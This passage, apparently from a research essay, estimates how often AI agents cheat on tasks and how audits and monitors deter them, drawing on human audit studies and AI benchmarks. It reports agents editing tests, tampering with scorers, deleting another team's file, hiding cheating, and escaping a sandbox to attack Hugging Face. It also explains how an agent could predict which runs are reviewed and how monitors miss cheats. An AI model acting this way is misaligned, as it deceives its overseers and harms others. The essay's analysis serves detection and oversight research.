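In the therapy experiment, by contrast, the model learned to behave differently with different users, plausibly because those users rewarded opposite behavior and the model could tell them apart. In OpenAI's experiment, the other 95% of the training data may not have rewarded dishonesty strongly enough for the model to learn to behave differently on that data. The study didn't vary the strength of that reward. A useful follow-up would combine trait training with coding tasks that have a known loophole and continue until the model had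 been rewarded many times for using it.

OpenAI also found that the trained model was harder to corrupt. After further training on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that this comparison can't separate the effect of trait training from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

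### Audits of village roads

Field experiments on people measure real misconduct with money at stake, though they can't show what a language model will do. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road. A national program gave a typical village about $8,800, and local officials could steal some of it by billing for rock that never arrived or for work that villagers had done for free.

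Normally a village had a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly selected some districts, and before construction began, the audit agency told every participating village in them that it was certain to be audited. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

To measure theft independently, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Others on the team collected local prices and wages. Olken also built four short test roads to measure how much material disappears in honest construction. Missing spending is the difference between what a village said its road cost and what the team estimated it cost.

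| | No audit announced | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing spending, road only | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Missing spending, road and related works such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% |

The chance of an audit rose 25-fold, but missing spending fell by only about a third. The result for roads alone is borderline (p = 0.058), and one analysis reduces the estimated effect from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8. The result that includes related works is more robust.

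Much of the remaining theft probably persisted because audits rarely led to punishment. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as an incomplete ledger or a missing receipt. These problems were a sign of theft, since villages with better paperwork had less money missing. But a missing receipt doesn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Olken estimates that audits brought missing spending down to about 6% in villages where the head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

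Some of the misconduct may also have shifted to hiring. The auditors inspected accounts and construction but didn't ask who had been given jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of village officials eight points more likely. On average, only 30% of households had such work. Other people with many social connections didn't get significantly more jobs under the audits, and officials' relatives were more likely to hold the better-paid positions. Both findings count against the explanation that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but Olken considers the evidence for favoritism suggestive but not conclusive.

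In a separate part of the experiment, villagers did the checking. Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which raised attendance by about 40%. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points but missing materials didn't fall, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had as strong a reason to check the materials. Materials made up a much larger share of the cost, so total theft hardly changed. People who rate AI agents may also mainly check the part of the result that affects them.

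### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly report from a private auditor. The plants choose and pay these auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants.

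At these plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. The fee covered the cost of taking actual measurements, which the usual price often did not. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, and the most accurate half of the auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

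Under the old system, auditors often reported less pollution than there was. At plants that remained under that system, auditors reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while independent measurements put 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely indicated that a plant complied.

The reforms reduced such false readings by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the reformed plants than at the others. Their behavior depended on who paid and checked them, much as the model in the therapy experiment treated users differently depending on what those users rewarded.

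The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. But almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it risked little from an accurate report.

The reforms were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Auditors could still have gained customers by being lenient if they had not been randomly assigned, and they could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers if nobody had repeated their measurements.

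In a parallel experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections and chose the plants for the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. A 2014 version of the study reports that the selected plants were more than twice as likely to receive a citation, but no more likely to face a costly penalty. Their average emissions didn't fall significantly.

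Random selection was part of the problem. When inspectors chose for themselves, they might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. In simulations based on the experiment, visits the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most.

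### Teachers who changed the answers

School testing is a close human parallel to an outcome filter. According to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, some California teachers could earn up to $25,000 extra if scores rose sharply. In other states, years of bad results could force a school's entire staff to reapply for their jobs. A teacher can raise scores by teaching better or by altering answer sheets, and you can't tell which from the total score.

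Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for altered answers in test data from Chicago's public elementary schools, using both unexpected swings in a class's scores and suspicious patterns in its answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. Such cheating became noticeably more common after fairly small changes in incentives.

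This study measured cheating without changing how closely anyone checked, so it can't show how much closer checking would reduce cheating. It does show that re-examining the same data can expose a deviation that the outcome conceals. In 2002 the Chicago schools retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision. Scores dropped sharply in the classes that the method had flagged for cheating, but classes with large gains and no suspicious answers kept their gains. Jacob and Levitt conclude that the method could distinguish cheating from outstanding teaching.

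The estimate gives some support to each side. Cheating was common enough to matter and responded to incentives, but the method flagged only about one classroom in 20, even though teachers could benefit from altering answers. Because the figure is a minimum, the true share may have been much higher, especially if some teachers cheated in ways that left no unusual pattern.

### Why more checking worked better in some places

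The three experiments with inspectors and auditors differed in much more than the amount of checking.

| | Village road audits | Extra plant inspections | Reformed pollution audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of checking | From 4% to 100% of villages | Doubled | 20% of readings repeated |
| Could checkers establish misconduct? | Rarely | Often, but they found no more extreme polluters | Yes, by measuring again |
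| Could people see it coming? | Yes, months ahead | Regulator chose plants at random | No, the visits were unannounced |
| Cost of being caught | Mainly embarrassment | Usually small | Lower pay from the second year |
| Effect | Missing money fell by about 30% | Compliance rose slightly | False readings fell by about 80% |

The percentages in the last row aren't directly comparable, because stealing from a road budget and inventing a pollution reading are different kinds of misconduct. But the amount of checking doesn't predict the effect on its own, since repeating one reading in five, with money at stake, coincided with a much larger change than auditing every village.

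The break-even formula covers part of this, because coverage also depends on recognizing misconduct. Audits that are certain to happen but seldom produce proof can still mean low coverage. But the formula assumes that a caught run is merely discarded. A large enough penalty can make up for low coverage, as in the earlier example of the agent that hid failed installations. With 10% coverage, the loss from being caught must be more than ten times the gain to deter misconduct. The penalty was probably far below that level for village officials who expected an awkward meeting, and closer to it for those about to face an election.

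Coverage falls further if the agent can predict which runs will be read. Suppose a developer reads one run in five and recognizes every deviation in it, but the agent can identify three quarters of those runs in advance. If the agent behaves well in the runs it identifies and deviates in the rest, it deviates in the 80% of runs that nobody reads and in the 5% that are read but that it failed to identify. The developer then catches only 5 of every 85 deviations, so coverage falls from 20% to about 6%.

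Inspections work better when they focus on likely offenders, but an agent that learns the pattern can deviate where inspections are less likely. A developer could spend most of its review time on runs that involve hard tasks or vulnerable users and still pick some runs at random, just as the engineers in Gujarat picked some of the auditors' readings at random.

People also respond to checks that haven't happened yet. In Indonesia, the audits reduced theft about as much in villages where the auditors came only after the road was finished, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough. An agent that lists test dates out of unthinking habit wouldn't respond to a threat, and the habit would weaken only as developers caught and discarded runs that showed it. An agent that understands how developers check its work might respond to an announced check, but it might also shift to something the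 check won't cover, as the village officials apparently did.

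## How often working AI agents cheat

To apply the break-even formula to real agents, a developer needs to know how often the agents deviate, how often a deviation passes, and how often honest work passes. Public tests rarely report all three. Most give a single "cheating rate", where cheating means taking a forbidden or unintended route to the goal. These rates are hard to compare because some count every run in which an agent cheats and others count only runs in which the cheating works.

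### A wide spread between models

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) runs each model five times on every variant of its scenarios, which come from 11 environments. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A filter that checked only the free space would have kept this run.

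| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The odds of cheating are about 200 times as high for the last model as for the first. Developers train all such agents partly on outcomes, so outcome selection alone can't determine how often a model cheats. The models may have started with different tendencies, trained on tasks with different loopholes, or gone through different checks. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, which doesn't fit the idea that more training on outcomes always produces more cheating.

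The exact ranking is less certain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. An agent that cheated in every run of one scenario and in no others would score 4%, the same as an agent that cheated in one out of 25 runs of every scenario. The first agent would resemble the selective agent that took shortcuts only on hard tasks. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can check for this pattern.

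### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a language model to change the tests in existing coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that f(2) is 4, a "one-off" task has a test that expects 5, and a "conflicting" task has one test that expects 4 and another that expects 5. The prompt told agents to stop and report a faulty test instead of writing code to get past it, so any run that passed had cheated.

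GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks made from real software bugs. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of shorter programming puzzles. One GPT-5 patch created a value that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how often a test had called it and gave a different answer the second time. Most Claude patches that passed edited the tests.

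Each of these figures is the share of runs in which the agent tries to cheat, multiplied by d, the pass rate of those attempts. That share can't exceed 100%, so GPT-5's d on the one-off software bugs must be at least 76%.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the short puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest. On the software bugs, the stricter prompt only reduced its rate from 66% to 54%. Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help then lowered the rate to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

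Newer models differ widely in how they behave on impossible coding tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested each model on 120 of them.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

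The two Claude models reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 runs. The other two never edited the test file but rewrote the solution to satisfy the bad test.

An outcome filter would discard all 240 Claude runs and keep 223 of the other 240. Selecting by test results would therefore discourage the behavior the Claude models showed, so that behavior probably came from another part of their training.

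GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models each chose the shortcut in none of 200 written dilemmas, so asking them beforehand would not have revealed the difference.

### Cheating on tasks that agents can solve

Agents have an unusually strong incentive to cheat on impossible tasks, because they can't pass them honestly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 solvable cybersecurity exercises, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. When the prompt didn't warn against cheating, agents passed 41.5% of their runs, 26.1% honestly and 15.4% by cheating, for instance by finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the evaluation's own files. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1% of passes.

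The agents cheated in 33.0% of runs overall, which makes it possible to estimate both pass rates:

- d = 15.4/33.0 ≈ 47% for runs with cheating,
- h = 26.1/67.0 ≈ 39% for runs without it.

Without checks, the odds of cheating would then grow by a factor of about 1.2 per round, and the break-even coverage would be about 17%. This estimate is probably too low, because agents often try honest work first and cheat when they get stuck, as Gui found with coding models. The runs without cheating would then contain more of the easy tasks, which inflates h. If honest work would have succeeded in only 20% of the runs where agents cheated, the break-even coverage for those runs would be 57%.

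Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating, but unevenly. Under the harshest warning, the average rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.2%, the highest of any model, to zero. Four models, however, cheated more after a warning. The cheating that remained shifted from web searches toward probing the evaluation's infrastructure, so a developer who monitored only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

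The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found lower rates on its own cybersecurity tasks. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested attempted to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. A Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made 67 attempts in 475 runs. AISI counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, so these figures don't show how many would have passed a filter.

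Agents also cheat on solvable coding tasks. The full version of *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, which found that Claude Opus had exploited the code's version history in 18–25% of its passing attempts.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, was already reporting cheating in its own tests before these studies. In one case, OpenAI's o3 altered the timing function to trick the scoring program. 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), another Chinese news report, reports that METR found a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any model it had previously tested. METR's estimates of how long a task the model could complete on its own ranged from 11.3 to 270 hours. The estimate presumably depends on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated, and such a wide range makes this standard measure of ability almost useless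 for this model.

METR also keeps a list of *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In five of the incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

In a more organized case in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. This is much closer to strategic concealment than the list of five dates, because the agents were explicitly trying to fool the filter.

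### How difficulty changes the rate

The theory predicts that agents will cheat more on harder tasks, because honest work passes less often there. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports this, since models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. The paper's explanation is that training suppresses cheating only while models can still find an honest solution.

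Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The easier a software bug was in its original form, the more often agents passed its impossible version by cheating. The two results are compatible because the researchers had changed the tests so that h was zero for every task, which meant the original difficulty could affect only d. An agent often has to understand a program to cheat on it convincingly, so a hard task can lower d as well as h.

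Zhong and colleagues also let agents submit several times and told them which tests had failed. This raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting software bugs from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original bugs from 80% to 83%.

Greater ability can also increase cheating by helping an agent find more opportunities. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues that lead to the answer and records whether agents find and use them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer models and used a smaller share of those they found. But the two older models also differed greatly from each other. When asked to work out where a photograph was taken, GPT-5 cheated in 95% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none.

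### Thinking about the grader during training

Developers publish some evidence from training in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. Højmark and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. The monitor detected awareness of a grader, which isn't cheating in itself, in about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled.

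System cards are less consistent about cheating itself. According to *Every Model Cheats*, Anthropic excluded runs with cheating from the software engineering scores in Claude Opus 4.7's system card but didn't apply the same check to the cybersecurity scores.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined the written reasoning of o3 during its reinforcement learning. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario the model is in. Metagaming increased on both safety tests and ordinary engineering tasks, in some tests even though the model's reasoning didn't get longer. The model also began to search its environment for a grader more often.

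Even so, the researchers saw successful reward hacking only very rarely throughout this part of training. A habit of thinking about the grader can also spread because it is useful in honest work, for example when it helps the agent guess which details the tests will check.

Later training reduced metagaming sharply in some tests. In one that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. Outside tests, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of its internal coding conversations, but this figure also counts only metagaming that the model wrote down.

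### Cheating that nobody caught

Almost all of these rates count only detected cheating. This is a serious limitation here, because undetected cases are the most likely to enter the training data.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents of misbehaving agents and labels 217 of them as reward hacking. The list can't be used to calculate how often agents cheat, because it includes only incidents that users noticed and chose to post about, and nobody knows how many runs they came from.

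Professional audits have a milder version of the same problem. The US standards agency NIST audited agent logs and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. This removes false alarms but can't recover cases that the first search missed, as NIST acknowledges. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes. The two audits covered different models and conditions and used different denominators, so missed cases explain only part of the gap, and the size of that part is unknown.

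ImpossibleBench can measure how many cheats a monitor misses, because every passing run is known to be a cheat. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read such runs. The monitors recognized 86–89% of the cheats on short puzzles but only 42–65% on bug-fixing tasks. In one run, the agent was supposed to replace outdated settings but kept giving them priority, as the faulty test required. The agent called this "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

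If a monitor detects between 42% and 65% of cheating runs, a detected rate of 10% means a true rate of between 15% and 24%. Detected rates can also mislead when comparing models. A model that cheats in 10% of runs and is caught in 8% of those has the same detected rate, 0.8%, as one that cheats in 0.8% of runs and is always caught.

Agents' own accounts don't reliably reveal cheating. AISI found that models often failed to admit cheating when asked, and often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of cheating runs contained an explicit rationale, so reading the reasoning is useful in some settings. But a developer who relied on it there would have missed the other 28%.

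### Estimating the missed cases with two detectors

A developer can estimate how often agents cheat, including the cases nobody catches, with the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. The developer can use two independent detectors, such as an AI monitor and a person, and see what share of the cases caught by one were also caught by the other.

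Suppose the monitor flags 40 cheating runs, the person flags 30, and 12 runs appear on both lists. The person found 12 of the monitor's 40 cases, or 30%. If the person finds 30% of all cheating runs, the 30 on the person's list imply a total of 100. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers flagged by each detector and m is the number flagged by both. Together they found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different runs, so about 42 went unseen.

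The estimate is too low if both detectors miss the same kind of cheating. Suppose another 100 runs cheat in a way that neither detector can recognize. The three counts stay the same, so the formula still gives 100, but the true total is 200.

The effect is similar when some of the same cheats are easy for both detectors to catch. On software bugs, the weaker monitor in ImpossibleBench caught about 46% of the cheats and the stronger one about 61% (the midpoints of their ranges). If their mistakes were independent, 21% would escape both. If the stronger monitor also caught everything the weaker one caught, 39% would escape, but the formula would wrongly imply that none had. Two models from the same developer may well miss the same cheats.

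The estimate can also be too high if the two detectors look for different kinds of cheating. One that checks only for edited test files and one that checks only for hard-coded answers will rarely flag the same run, so m will be small. False alarms also inflate the estimate, so someone should confirm the flagged runs before calculating it.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, AI judges, and a check for edited test files as ways of detecting cheating, and compared all three with human review. The AI judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. This is encouraging for detecting blatant cheating, but shared blind spots are most likely in ambiguous cases.

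### Observed rates in the odds formula

The available figures allow a rough comparison between an easy and a hard task. For the easy task, h is 83%, the average pass rate on the original software bugs in ImpossibleBench. For the hard task, h is 2.5%, the share of programs in *ProgramBench* (2026) on which Claude Opus 4.6 passed at least 95% of the tests. Agents in that benchmark rebuild entire programs from scratch. GPT-5's results on impossible tasks suggest a d between 76% and 100%, and the table uses this range for both tasks.

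| | Software bugs | Rebuilding programs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful pass rate h | 83% | 2.5% |
| Change in the odds per round, unchecked | × 0.9 to 1.2 | × 30 to 40 |
| Break-even coverage | 0–17% | about 97% |
| Change in the odds if a monitor reads every run and recognizes 65% of deviations | × 0.3 to 0.4 | × 11 to 14 |

The monitor that easily controls cheating on the software bugs is far too weak to control it on the programs. On the hard task, d may well be lower than 76%, but even if it were 10%, cheating would gain by a factor of four per round and the break-even coverage would be 75%.

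When *ProgramBench* gave agents internet access and told them not to cheat, a majority of nine AI judges flagged 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's for cheating. *ProgramBench* describes this detection as unreliable and recommends blocking internet access entirely.

The table combines different models and benchmarks because no published study reports h and d for the same agent on the same tasks, sorted by difficulty. A developer could measure h by closing the known loopholes and running the agent again, and d by telling the agent to take the shortcut and counting how often it passes. It is harder to measure how often monitors recognize cheating in everyday work, because outside impossible tasks nobody has a complete list of the cheats. Developers also don't publish how many runs with undetected cheating end up in their training data. That number determines whether any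 of these rates affect the next model.
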